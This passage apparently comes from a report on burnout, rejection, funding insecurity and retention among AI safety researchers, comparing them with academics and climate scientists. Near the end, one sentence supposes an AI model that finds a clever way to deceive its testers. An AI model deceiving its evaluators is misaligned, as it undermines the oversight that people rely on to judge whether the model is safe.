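In a hand count of 647 current and former fellows from nine of the later-stage programmes, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done both. The share who went on to another fellowship was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, which many people may use as a stepping stone.

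A second fellowship isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, since some people need six months of training and others need three. But the count probably understates how often people seek another fellowship, because current fellows hadn't yet had time to start a second one and unsuccessful repeat applicants aren't counted.

The most detailed figures on what happens afterwards come from the spring 2024 extension. Of the 18 people who updated MATS five months after it ended, six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates and three had no paid position. MATS reports in one place that 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and in another that about 17% had found work at established ones. The figures differ by two people, possibly because of a looser definition. MATS found no clear case of someone joining a frontier AI company as they had planned.

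Those 18 people were half of a cohort of 36, so the cohort's unemployment rate could have been anywhere from 8%, if everyone who didn't reply had a job, to 58%, if none of them did. Even if the 18 were a random sample of fellows in general, three unemployed people out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 39%.

The results of these surveys depend heavily on who replies. In the third quarter of 2025, four people whose latest cohort was this one answered a later MATS survey, and all four said they worked at an AI safety organisation. The three without jobs may have found them by then, or may not have replied. MATS warns that the people who answered were disproportionately engaged and successful.

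MATS's recent job advert, *Extension Program Manager*, says that fellows typically finish the extension with their next step secured. Its examples of next steps include "pursuing" an academic position or independent funding, and Nadia could be doing either while living on her savings.

### Rejection without an explanation

Most people never reach the extension. Applicants often learn very little about why they were rejected. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. Applicants who are repeatedly told to take courses they have already finished may feel that they will never progress beyond the introductory stage. Many organisations send the same letter to people who narrowly missed a place and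 people who were never in contention.

When a rejection comes without an explanation, Nadia has to guess the reason, and a person who already feels like an impostor will probably choose the harshest one. We can estimate how much a rejection should lower her confidence. Suppose that 11% of applicants are well suited to a fellowship, and that the fellowship accepts a quarter of them and 3% of the others. About 5.4% of all applicants then get in, which is close to MATS's rate. If Nadia thought she had a 50% chance of being well suited, one rejection should lower that to 44%.

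Five independent rejections should lower it to 22%, but rejections in this field are rarely independent. Five fellowships may all have rejected her because she has no published paper, in which case she learns little from the fifth rejection that she didn't learn from the first. Figures from SPAR, a research programme that lets people apply to several projects at once, fit this pattern. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about 52% of people who sent eight would have been accepted. The shortfall may also be because people who sent many applications were weaker candidates or took less care over each one.

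The most common practical advice in the letters is to publish work. This is especially hard for someone who feels like an impostor. She keeps her draft to herself because she expects readers to decide she isn't good enough, so nobody corrects its mistakes or praises its good parts. She then has no public work to cite in her next application, and another fellowship rejects her. Rejection, self-doubt and lack of feedback can each make the others worse in this way, even if her ability hasn't changed.

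No study has followed applicants to see how often rejection discourages them, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In the discussion around *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, a newcomer describes six months of "floundering" and applying to one fellowship after another without success. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a student who spent more than two hours applying for a university club's introductory course. After the club rejected him, he lost interest and went into ordinary machine learning. We can't tell whether he was discouraged or had never been very committed. A commenter on Arb Research's report thought that rejection mostly hurts people who are unsure of themselves and want permission to begin.

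Kidd has described how daunting the field's standards can feel. He came to the field from physics, and in his first month someone told him that newcomers have to work out "what tier of god-tier" they are. He has had to confront his limitations many times since. He also says rejection may hurt more in AI safety than elsewhere because the field is so small. Someone rejected by Harvard can go to another good university, but for someone rejected from AI safety, the best alternative may be a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job. Either can feel like a waste to a person who expects transformative AI within a few years.

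Rejected researchers also keep hearing that the field is desperately short of talent, but the worst shortage is in other roles. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applications but no more than five suitable people. Nadia could easily take "we need more people" as a judgement on her, when it refers to a job she never applied for.

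Some programmes handle rejection better. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that invites overqualified people to teach. MATS has sent long, personal comments to at least one applicant who reached its third round, though language models wrote much of the text. If MATS staff spent 15 minutes on detailed feedback for each of the roughly 2,080 applicants they didn't choose, it would take 520 hours, or 13 weeks of one person's full-time work.

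Kairos, which runs several training programmes, is building a shared directory so that organisations can see promising people from one another's hiring rounds, with the applicants' consent (*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, 2026). The directory could help many narrowly rejected applicants find work elsewhere, but it could also make rejections even less independent if a poor interview in March influences a different employer in June.

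### Late money, lost money and the FTX collapse

A late funding decision can be harder to live with than a refusal. A researcher who is turned down can start looking for a job, but one who is still waiting has to decide whether to take a job she doesn't want, borrow money, or keep working unpaid on a project the funder may never support. She can't sign a lease or promise a collaborator that she will still be there in a few months. Her research suffers too, because starting a year-long project seems reckless when she can only cover ten weeks' rent.

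The people who run programmes for newcomers can be equally insecure. While 130 people were taking part in AI Safety Camp's projects, its organisers wrote in a funding appeal that "our personal runways are running out". Five more donors had offered $7,000 in total, but would get it back unless the organisers raised another $21,000. Arb Research estimated that the camp spent $12,000 to $30,000 to produce one new researcher, so the combined $28,000 was near the top of the range for a single person. The camp survived, but its organisers had faced losing their income halfway through a season even though the camp was good value for money.

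The worst funding shock in the field's history came in November 2022. Earlier that year, people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had launched the Future Fund, which gave money quickly and generously to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, saying it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

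By the time of the collapse, someone who had been promised money but not paid might already have left a job or moved to another country. Someone who had been paid couldn't safely spend the money, because the bankrupt company's lawyers could try to recover it for creditors. A researcher who had received $40,000 and spent $25,000 on rent might wonder whether she was in debt. She might also feel that she ought to return the rest to customers who had lost their savings, whatever the law required. Effective Ventures, a group of charities at the centre of effective altruism, later agreed to pay back nearly $27 million.

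Open Philanthropy, the other large funder, invited applications from people who had lost grants. That reduced the damage, but it also meant that many researchers were competing for its help at the same time. When a major funder fails, a researcher's friends may lose their income in the same week, so they may be less able to offer her a spare room or other support than if only she had been refused a grant.

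We don't know how much the collapse harmed grantees' mental health. The second effective altruism mental health survey had closed ten months earlier, and Greenberg's came more than three years later.

### Working alone, living far away and being hard to understand

The loneliness or isolation that about a third of Greenberg's respondents reported combines several problems that need different solutions.

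Some researchers work alone, without a manager to set priorities or colleagues who might notice a bug in an experiment. In terms of the job demands-resources model, they lack the resources of feedback and support, but their research is just as difficult. Fellows on the 2024 MATS extension valued their freedom, and none left early. But mentors were less involved than in the main programme, and some fellows felt more isolated. Their advice to the next group included "Don't isolate yourself in pursuit of productivity" and a suggestion to find collaborators early.

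Living far from a hub is a separate problem from working alone, which an independent researcher may do in Berkeley with fifty peers within walking distance. A remote employee in Nairobi may talk to her team all day and still have nobody nearby to socialize with who does similar work. In 2024, 45% of the extension fellows worked remotely, mostly because of visas or for personal reasons. Britain let people stay for up to six months of independent research, while the United States usually limited visitors to three. Some fellows worried that they would have no local research community if they returned to places such as India.

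Other people have plenty of company but can't explain what is bothering them. A coach who works with people in the field repeatedly hears that when they mention their anxiety to a friend, they end up giving a 20-minute lecture on alignment and timelines, or the friend quickly reassures them that somebody must have it under control. The friend can help without agreeing with them, but needs enough background to understand what they are afraid of. Therapists often lack that background too. The coach acknowledges having a professional interest in the problem, and hears mainly from people who have sought help.

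Politicians and technology executives have mocked fears about AI, which makes these conversations harder to start because a researcher may expect to be mocked too.

A desk in a shared office could help someone who works alone, and a visa could help someone who lives far from other researchers. Neither would make Nadia's brother understand her job. If she moves to Berkeley, she may no longer work alone or live far from other researchers, but she may see even less of him.

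### When everyone you know does the same work

Constellation is a shared office in Berkeley for people from many AI safety organisations. In summer 2026, Constellation and Kairos hosted the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme for "generalists", who run projects and organisations rather than do research. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* lists projects including workshops for career changers, training for new managers and support for university groups.

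One participant wrote that people that summer could work, live and eat lunch with others in the field, then see them again at evening events. The participant enjoyed much of this because it made collaboration easy and an unusual career less lonely, but also saw a fair amount of burnout. Some residents still felt isolated.

One resident arrived with good connections, expecting to make a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly, returned to a more conventional path and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing before. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. They already had trouble separating work from private life, and in Berkeley AI safety came up at lunch, at home and at parties. A senior programme manager suggested that high moral stakes make it hard to stop working even when hours are moderate.

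That is one person's experience in an unusually intense setting. Several residents also had senior collaborators who communicated badly, left expectations unclear or forgot about tasks that weren't urgent. Spending a week guessing what her manager wants may exhaust a newcomer regardless of her housemates.

A hub also makes a researcher's social circle a source of jobs and references. When MATS asked former fellows what they had gained, 32 named research or technical skills, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a mentor's reference. So Nadia has good reasons to go to the party. But if her housemate works for an organisation that might hire her, she may not admit at home that she is exhausted and having doubts, and she could lose a friend, a home and a reference in a single argument.

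People's sense of what is normal shifts too. One of the writer's colleagues was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of people around him so closely that someone else could tell whom he had been copying. The writer noticed a change in which career choices seemed reasonable. If everyone at dinner has dropped out of university or left a stable job, doing so can seem less drastic than it is.

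### What relatives and old friends might notice

Parents, partners and old friends knew these researchers before they entered the field, so they may notice changes that newer friends miss. Greenberg's 28% figure for relationship difficulties doesn't show whether the work caused them. A researcher might quarrel with her father about AI or about money, and a partner might resent a move to California more than the work that prompted it.

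The writer from the Generator Residency planned to investigate this through SPAR in autumn 2026. The plan was to interview people in AI safety about particular events, such as a conversation that went badly or explaining a career change, and to talk directly to some of their relatives, friends and former colleagues. The main output would be a practical guide. The project has no reported results yet.

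The plan separates judgements that are easy to confuse. A mother may believe that AI is dangerous and still think her child is crazy to leave university. An old friend may respect the work but find the person doing it intense and tiring to talk to. A former colleague may take the problem seriously but think the organisations look amateurish. Nadia might answer each of them with another argument about AI risk, but that wouldn't address their concerns. Her mother wants to know how she will pay the rent, and her friend would like to talk about something else.

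The writer expects to worry less if the first ten interviews suggest that relationships are mostly fine, but ten interviews can't settle how common serious strain is. Even if none of ten randomly chosen people reported any, the true share could still be as high as 26%. These people also won't be a random sample, because researchers who no longer speak to their parents are unlikely to pass on their parents' phone numbers.

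## Why do people burn out, and how many leave?

Ruth and Nadia could burn out for different reasons. A two-year contract might be enough for Nadia to recover, but Ruth already has a steady job. People in the field have proposed at least six explanations for burnout, which lead to different predictions about who will suffer most and what will help.

### Six explanations and what they predict

| Main cause | Who should suffer most | What should bring relief |
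|---|---|---|
| Too many hours | Staff close to a model's release | A shorter week |
| Lack of hope | People who think their work will fail, whatever their hours | A more promising project, or good news about AI |
| Moral stakes | People who think every hour matters, even if they work 40 a week | A limit on what they feel they owe |
| Poor management | People with absent or confusing managers, whatever they believe about AI | A better manager |
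| Insecure careers | Fellows and independent researchers | A long contract |
| Selection | People who were anxious or perfectionist before they joined | Treatment, more than any change of job |

Kat Woods, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Nonlinear, argues in *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* that overwork usually isn't the cause of burnout. She thinks people burn out because they don't expect their work to succeed and believe they will die if it fails. Many people she knows took weeks or months off and came back to the same problem. This is evidence against simple tiredness, but it doesn't show that hopelessness is the cause, since someone who returns to a 60-hour week or a chaotic manager would probably relapse too.

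Greenberg's survey gives some reason to doubt that hopelessness is the usual cause of burnout. Burnout affected 59% of his respondents, but only 29% reported hopelessness or depression. Even if every hopeless respondent had also burned out, about half of the burned-out respondents would not have reported hopelessness. Woods could still be right, because some of them may have burned out years ago and regained hope since.

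Woods suggests a way for people to check their own case. Someone who feels hopeless about most plans, including plans unrelated to AI, is probably already depressed, and the depression is affecting how she sees her work. If she has given AI safety poor odds for years and felt well for most of that time, something other than those odds has probably changed.

Moral stakes should put more pressure on researchers who think their project could prevent a catastrophe than on those who think it is futile, because the first group has more reason to feel guilty about stopping work for the day. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking researchers how likely they think their work is to succeed, but nobody has published such a comparison.

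Better evidence about management comes from universities. In early 2021 Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022) surveyed 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin for *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction*. People who were happier with their supervision, work-life balance and holidays had lower burnout scores. Satisfaction with workload didn't improve the prediction of burnout, although respondents named workload as one of the main contributors to their problems. People doing individual doctorates had higher burnout scores than those in structured programmes, which suggests that independent AI safety researchers may also be at higher risk. All the answers came from one questionnaire, though, so burnout may have led people to judge their supervisors more harshly.

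Working hours still seem to matter. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found that people who worked longer hours had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, as did those with less satisfactory relationships with their supervisors.

Poor management is likely in AI safety for reasons specific to the field. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the field had too few senior people to supervise the juniors entering it. The writer who spent the summer at the Generator Residency suspects that the field also rewards people more for being brilliant in an emergency than for giving clear instructions or keeping ordinary promises. A junior researcher with such a manager may go a month without help, then get excellent help the night before a deadline.

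Job insecurity drives some people away. After years of applying for suitable jobs, one former fellow wrote in MATS's 2024 alumni survey that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me". In Berlin, however, unhappiness with career prospects didn't help to predict burnout, although people who were unhappy with their prospects tended to be more anxious and depressed. Job insecurity also doesn't easily explain why salaried staff at Britain's AI Security Institute have taken leave.

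Burnout probably depends partly on who enters the field, since most of Greenberg's respondents were under 45 and the British study found more symptoms among younger people and perfectionists. Of the Berlin researchers, 16% already had a psychiatric diagnosis when they started their doctorates. About half of that group received another diagnosis afterwards, compared with 13% of the others. But the others were a much larger group and accounted for more of the new diagnoses, roughly 24 people against 17. Temperament therefore can't explain everything, although some of these people might have become ill in any job.

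Surroundings can also make people feel inadequate. *PhD Imposter Syndrome* found that doctoral students who felt they didn't belong among scholars were more likely to feel like impostors five months later, and that feeling like an impostor predicted increases in depression. A newcomer to AI safety could easily follow the same pattern after several fellowships reject them without explanation.

### Existential stakes or an ordinary competitive job?

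In 2026, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether AI safety is special. A commenter who posts as zsolt kelly bene suggested that the field has copied a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status, uncertain careers and people willing to sacrifice other parts of their lives to succeed. The commenter thought this was a duller explanation for the distress than the exceptional importance of the work, which they found suspiciously flattering. They used an AI model to find comparable figures for early-career academics.

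Some of those who work with people in the field think the causes are specific to it. Ivanov, the psychotherapist, wrote in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that the problems arise because this "is not an ordinary field to work in". *Knowing too much alone*, a coach's 2026 post, compares the distress to that of climate scientists as evidence accumulates, but acknowledges that this is an analogy and that the coach knew of no study of AI safety workers.

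The table below sets Greenberg's figures beside the academic ones.

| Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics | Why the figures don't match |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of PhD students put work-life balance among their top five concerns | A ranking doesn't show how serious a concern is |
| 60% had imposter syndrome | 42% of PhD students in an Australian study often had impostor thoughts | One question asked about frequency and the other didn't |
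| 54% had anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant anxiety | Ordinary worry is much commoner than clinical anxiety |
| 29% had hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant depression | People can feel hopeless about AI without being depressed |
| 32% were lonely or isolated | 24% of Berlin doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely | The Berlin figure omits milder loneliness and comes from a lockdown |
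| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research over work-related mental health | The postdoc figure excludes people who only considered cutting back |

The 78% comes from a 2019 survey by the journal *Nature* of about 6,300 PhD students. Inside Higher Ed confirmed the number, but also reported that imposter syndrome was among the students' smallest concerns. When *Nature* asked students in a later survey how concerned they were about work-life balance, 41% said they were very concerned. The different wording could explain much of the drop from 78%.

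The figures for anxiety and depression come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, which pooled nine studies for anxiety and 16 for depression. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. In Berlin, only 4% passed the threshold for anxiety and 21% for depression. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, a study of about 1,225 people, reported 34% and 57%. AI safety could therefore look healthier or sicker than academia depending on which study is used for the comparison.

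In June and July 2020, when many laboratories had closed, Nature polled more than 7,600 postdocs, a group it describes as self-selecting. Its editorial reports that 23% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work and another 26% wanted help. The pandemic may have raised these figures, and Greenberg's survey came six years later.

The comparison also omits Greenberg's finding that very few respondents appeared to have an anxiety or depressive disorder. By that measure, the respondents look healthier than PhD students. But Greenberg gave no exact number, and his questionnaires may have used a stricter threshold.

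A fairer comparison would ask both groups the same questions, which nobody has done for AI safety workers. *The challenges and mental health issues of academic trainees* describes a Flemish study that gave the same 12-symptom questionnaire to PhD students and to other highly educated people. The PhD students were roughly 1.5 to 4 times as likely to have each symptom.

One forum reader drew the opposite conclusion from the academic figures. The reader argued that academics have low pay, too many competitors and no job security, while AI safety is well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed without those problems, something else must be hurting them, and existential risk is the obvious candidate. The reader added that universities have known about their mental health crisis for decades without solving it, so they are a poor place to look for solutions.

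Kelly bene replied that many AI safety workers do have those problems. Fellowships last a few months and are followed by another round of applications, whereas postdoc contracts usually last years. AI safety can pay better, but stable jobs are scarce in both fields. This reply undermines the claim that existential risk must explain the similarity. It is a good answer for people like Nadia, but less convincing for people with permanent jobs at well-funded organisations.

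Neither argument shows how much the stakes add to burnout. Suppose that 20% of people in secure, ordinary jobs burn out, and that job insecurity and existential stakes each add 20 points. Burnout would then affect 40% of academics with insecure jobs, 40% of AI safety staff with secure jobs, and 60% of independent AI safety researchers, who face both. A survey of the field in which most respondents had secure jobs would find a rate close to academia's, even though the stakes had doubled those respondents' risk. To measure the effect of the stakes, researchers would have to compare people with equally secure jobs inside and outside the field.

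Ordinary working conditions are enough to produce rates like Greenberg's. Lenny's Newsletter reported record burnout in its 2026 survey of technology workers, few of whom work on existential risk. Existential risk may affect what people are distressed about more than it affects these rates. An alignment researcher might lie awake worrying about whether her son will grow up, where a postdoc might lose sleep over a rejected paper.

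The dispute affects what help employers should offer. Kelly bene argues that fixing a faulty career structure once is cheaper than paying to support each person it harms. But a two-year contract wouldn't help a researcher whose dread comes from the latest model, and she may need support from someone who understands that fear. Employers could reasonably start with clear instructions and longer contracts, which would be worth having even if the stakes cause most of the distress.

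### How many people leave?

Nobody publishes a departure rate for the whole field. The 45% figure Greenberg gave 80,000 Hours covers only thoughts of cutting back or leaving.

The best-known retention figure comes from MATS, which says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. A 2026 MATS announcement repeats the figure with the same cut-off date, so it doesn't cover newer graduates. The other 20% haven't all left, because some never found a job in the field. If every graduate had found one, and the typical graduate had finished two years earlier, the figure would imply that about 11% left each year.

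Of the 72 alumni who replied to MATS's 2024 survey, 49% worked or interned on alignment or control and 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. But only 46% of the alumni MATS asked replied, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. The 78% also counts a researcher on a six-month grant as retained, even though she might leave within months.

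A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. About 95% of the 106 whose cohorts MATS analysed reported working at an AI safety organisation. MATS treats this figure as an upper bound.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay estimated that 80% of 647 current and former fellows worked in AI safety. He extracted the data with AI tools and judged by eye what counted as AI safety work, so he advises treating the result as a rough indication. About 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies but weren't explicitly on safety teams. Someone who thinks those companies are making the danger worse might consider that a bigger loss than if the same people had moved to unrelated careers.

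These figures all describe former fellows, most of them early-career researchers. Nobody has comparable data on operations staff, government evaluators or people who have worked in the field for ten years.

### Leaving the field, changing jobs and losing a job

Researchers can leave an employer without leaving the field, so some departures harm AI safety research much less than others. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher announces that they are leaving Britain's AI Security Institute for family reasons and plan to start a non-profit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers who resign from a company on principle often stay in the field too, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic.

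Others reduce their involvement. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who still thought about alignment research in their spare time. An employer might count such a person as having left the field, though the person might not see it that way.

Some people leave because the money runs out. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an independent alignment researcher. The writer had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020 and says funding is the main requirement for the work. Better therapy might have made those years more pleasant, but it wouldn't have covered living expenses. The writer says people treated them well and urges others to stay.

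Employers also end jobs that people would have kept. Tech Brew (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that OpenAI dissolved the seven-person mission alignment team it had created in 2024. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became the company's "chief futurist". A count of resignations would not include any members who had to leave the field as a result.

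Surveys tend to miss people who have left the field. They stop reading the forum, their work email addresses expire, and they may not want to explain to a fellowship why its investment in them failed.

Surveys of current employees can make a workplace look healthier than it is because they miss people who have quit. Suppose that 100 people join an organisation, 30 burn out and half of those 30 quit. A survey of the remaining 85 employees would find 15 with burnout, or 18%, although 30% of the people who joined had burned out. If the organisation then replaced the 15 who quit with recruits who were not burned out, the rate would fall to 15% even though nothing about the job had improved.

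### What burnout costs the field

In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked the AI model Fable 5 how much output AI safety loses to mental health problems. Its estimate was 6–7% of the workforce's total output, with an 80% chance that the true loss was between about 3% and 13%. The writer had only skimmed the report, but found its conclusion fairly reasonable and guessed that the real loss was larger.

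We can test this with a simple formula:

share of output lost = share of people affected × average loss for each of them

In Greenberg's survey, 52% said their problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness. To lose 6.5% of total output, those people would have to lose an average of 12.5% each, or five hours of a 40-hour week. That is plausible, but small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

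| Share affected | Each loses 5% | Each loses 12.5% | Each loses 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, as reported | 2.6% | 6.5% | 13% |
| 35%, if affected people were twice as likely to answer | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.8% |

The top row covers almost exactly the model's range. Nobody has measured how much work an affected person loses, so the estimate is little more than a guess about that number. The calculation also leaves out people whose problems hurt their work only slightly, and people who have already quit.

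Employers couldn't measure lost output by counting sick days. *Predictors of UK postgraduate researcher attendance behaviours and mental health-related attrition intention* compared depression scores on a scale from 0 to 27. People who had worked while unwell averaged 11.0, against 6.3 for those who hadn't. The gap was smaller for time off: people who had taken it averaged 10.6, against 7.8 for those who hadn't. Much of the lost output may therefore come from people who are at work but getting little done.

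Even if the 6.5% figure is correct, it doesn't measure how much more AI safety loses than other fields. If similar employers lose 4% to mental health problems, the field's extra loss would be 2.5 percentage points. One commenter pointed out that the belief that makes people anxious often brought them into the field and makes them work hard, so an employer could gain the full 6.5% only by relieving the strain without weakening the motivation.

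The writer thought the field should pay at least millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, to reduce the loss by one percentage point. In a field with the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, one point equals 11 years of work each year. At a hypothetical annual cost of $200,000 per worker, that is $2.2 million, so the lower figure is reasonable. Spending $10 million a year would make sense only if a year of one person's work were worth more than $900,000.

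The loss is greater when an experienced researcher leaves than when a junior one does, partly because the employer may have dozens of qualified applicants for the junior job. An experienced researcher may know why an experiment failed three years ago, which results to distrust and which junior colleague needs help but won't ask for it, and little of this is in her notes. If her replacement starts at 40% of her output and improves steadily to match it after three years, the field loses the equivalent of 0.9 years of her work. If she also supervised four juniors who each lose a fifth of their output for six months, the field loses another 0.4 years of junior researchers' work.

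AI could make experienced people even more valuable. Teams at frontier companies told MATS that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. But some of these teams also said their way of working had completely changed in three years. An engineer's knowledge of an old codebase may soon be worthless, even if her judgement about which results to trust remains useful.

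### When leaving is a good outcome

A departure can be good for everyone. Woods advises people to stop doing work that they have rationally concluded is too unlikely to help. A researcher who stays on such a project out of guilt is unhappy and takes up a desk, a mentor's time and grant money that someone else could use. If her work makes dangerous models more capable, the field benefits as soon as she stops.

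The job may also be wrong for her. One former fellow told MATS that the programme had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, but wondered whether realising this was "for the better". If the runner-up for a job would do it 95% as well, the field loses very little when a miserable employee leaves, and she may gain years of happiness. She could also return later with skills from law, journalism or security that no fellowship teaches.

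Leaving is more likely to be a mistake when the employer could have fixed the problem, or when depression has made every future look pointless. A depressed researcher may give up work she would still value if she were well. Before leaving the field, she could try a different manager or project, or take leave, seek treatment and postpone the decision until she can enjoy things unrelated to AI.

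## What can be learned from climate scientists and other professions?

Few people have worked on AI safety for more than ten years, so a researcher who wonders whether she can keep going has few predecessors to ask. Other professions have faced parts of the same problem for longer, though none closely matches AI safety.

| Group | Do experts agree about the danger? | When does the harm happen? | Public recognition | Pay | Does the employer build the danger? |
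|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | No, estimates differ enormously | Perhaps within years | Growing, with some ridicule | High at companies, insecure on grants | Yes, at frontier companies |
| Climate scientists | Almost all agree | Already, and over decades | Wide concern, but political attacks | Academic salaries | Rarely |
| Atomic scientists after 1945 | Yes about the bomb, no about policy | Already, and at any moment | Very high | Secure salaries | Yes |
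| Clinicians | Mostly, about what a patient needs | Within hours or days | High | Varies widely | No, but it may prevent good care |
| Animal advocates | No, people disagree about what animals are owed | Every day | Low | Low or none | No |
| Red-teamers and content moderators | Mostly, about the worst material | While they work | Almost none | From very low to high | Often, for red-teamers |

### How climate scientists manage their feelings

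In *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain*, Head and Harada (2017) asked Australian climate scientists how they handle the emotions that come with their work. The scientists emphasised that they were dispassionate, pushed painful feelings aside, joked, and stopped thinking about work when they went home. One doubted they would be "in very good shape" if they thought about climate change all the time.

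The expectation among scientists that they stay detached encouraged this, and so did relentless attacks on their research by opponents of climate policy. One scientist said that anyone who let such attacks get them down was "no longer a climate scientist".

Head and Harada concluded that suppressing emotion helped the climate scientists they interviewed carry on, but also recommended that scientists acknowledge painful feelings and talk about them. Both could be right if suppression helps at first but wears people out over many years, though one round of interviews can't show that. People who couldn't detach themselves may also have left the field before the interviews.

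Curiosity helps some scientists too. Calabria and Marks (2024), in *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*, quote a researcher who delights in weather patterns as a scientist but finds them chilling as a human being. An AI safety researcher may feel the same about a model that has found a clever way to deceive its testers.

### How distressed are they?

Some of the earliest evidence comes from letters that climate scientists wrote for the "Is This How You Feel?" project. According to Calabria and Marks, Susan Clayton found frustration mentioned 13 times in 43 letters, concern and hopefulness 11 times each, and sadness nine times. Clayton pointed out in *Mental health risk and resilience among climate scientists* (2018) that these scientists are immersed in depressing information and may meet apathy, denial or hostility, but also have sources of resilience,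 including a sense of community.

Another team later analysed a larger set of the letters and found that fear and anger had become the most common emotions. Scientists who wrote a second time expressed more of both, and less hope based on specific signs of progress. They chose to write again, so they may not represent the others.

In 2021, *Nature* contacted 233 authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and 92 replied, according to Scientific American. Of those, 61% had felt anxiety, grief or other distress because of climate change, and 21% felt it frequently. Respondents also said climate change had affected their decisions about where to live (41%) and about having children (17%). The share of all 233 who had felt distress could be anywhere from 24%, if none of those who didn't reply had felt it, to 85%, if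 all of them had.

In 2024 Damian Carrington of the *Guardian* wrote to 843 senior IPCC authors, and 383 replied, Common Dreams reported. Asked how much warming they expected by 2100, 77% said at least 2.5°C. Only 6% expected warming to stay within the internationally agreed limit of 1.5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *World's top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target*. Carrington wrote that the personal anguish "blew me away", and that many respondents used words such as "hopeless" and "broken". However, the 77% figure is about expected warming, and the reports give no comparable figure for despair. The Conversation's *Here's how climate social scientists are finding their way* called such coverage "problematic", while agreeing that many climatologists are not OK.

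The more recent *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues, 2025) measured how far distress about climate change disrupts the lives of 249 climate researchers in Chile, which has had a long drought, huge fires and floods. 47% said they felt such distress frequently or every day. But on a questionnaire about its effects, the average score across the sample was 1.94 out of 5, where 1 means "never". Only 2% regularly had trouble sleeping because of climate change, and 4% regularly found it hard to concentrate.

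Greenberg's survey found much the same pattern. Many people struggled, but very few appeared to have a disorder. The two surveys covered groups with different fears, and together they give some support to the idea that people can be very worried about a catastrophe and still function. Neither survey had a comparison group, so we can't tell whether the work itself made anyone more distressed.

Sapiains and colleagues expected parents to be more anxious because they worry about their children's future, but people without children scored higher. This may be an effect of age rather than of having children. Younger researchers also scored higher and were probably less likely to be parents, and the comparison didn't adjust for age. Some anxious people may also have decided against having children, as some of the IPCC authors did.

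### What climate scientists have asked for

In a 2019 letter to *Science*, a group of marine scientists asked universities to support researchers who witness environmental destruction. They wanted the kind of training, debriefing after traumatic events, counselling and help from supervisors that many hospitals and armed forces already offer. One of them, Steve Simpson, said in *Front line scientists call for mental health support* (Conroy, 2020) that he had seen colleagues change discipline or leave science because they lacked such help.

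The ecologist Daniella Teixeira returned to her study site on Kangaroo Island after bushfires and found it "like a graveyard". She was uneasy when other researchers urged people to focus on action instead of sadness, because she thought this added another stigma. People in AI safety who advise one another to respond to dread by working could make the same mistake.

Conroy also describes a support group that the psychologist Maggie Turp ran for one term at a climate research institute in London. Members found public hostility and the pressure to remain objective the hardest parts of their work. Some seemed uncomfortable talking about their feelings in front of their boss, so Turp suggested mixing people from several institutions. This would be harder in AI safety, because group members from other organisations may review each other's job applications.

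Some climate researchers' complaints are about their workplaces rather than climate change. *Raising alarm bells for a struggling sector* (Steentjes and Roberts, 2024) cites a study in which two thirds of the participating climate academics were thinking of leaving the sector because their institutions or senior colleagues didn't support them. This figure is second-hand, from an opinion article, and doesn't show how many actually left. But it fits the evidence from Berlin doctoral researchers that supervision affects burnout even among people who don't study catastrophic risks.

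Climate scientists can take comfort in partial success, because preventing even a tenth of a degree of warming does some good. If warming passes 1.5°C, they still have a reason to try to keep it below 2°C. An AI safety researcher who expects AI to kill either everyone or nobody doesn't have that comfort. But she has more reason to hope that she is wrong, because experts disagree far more about AI than about whether humans are warming the planet.

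### Pre-traumatic stress

The psychologists Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin asked whether people can have symptoms of post-traumatic stress about an event that hasn't happened yet. They reworded questions about past trauma to be about the future and gave them to Danish soldiers before, during and after a deployment to Afghanistan.

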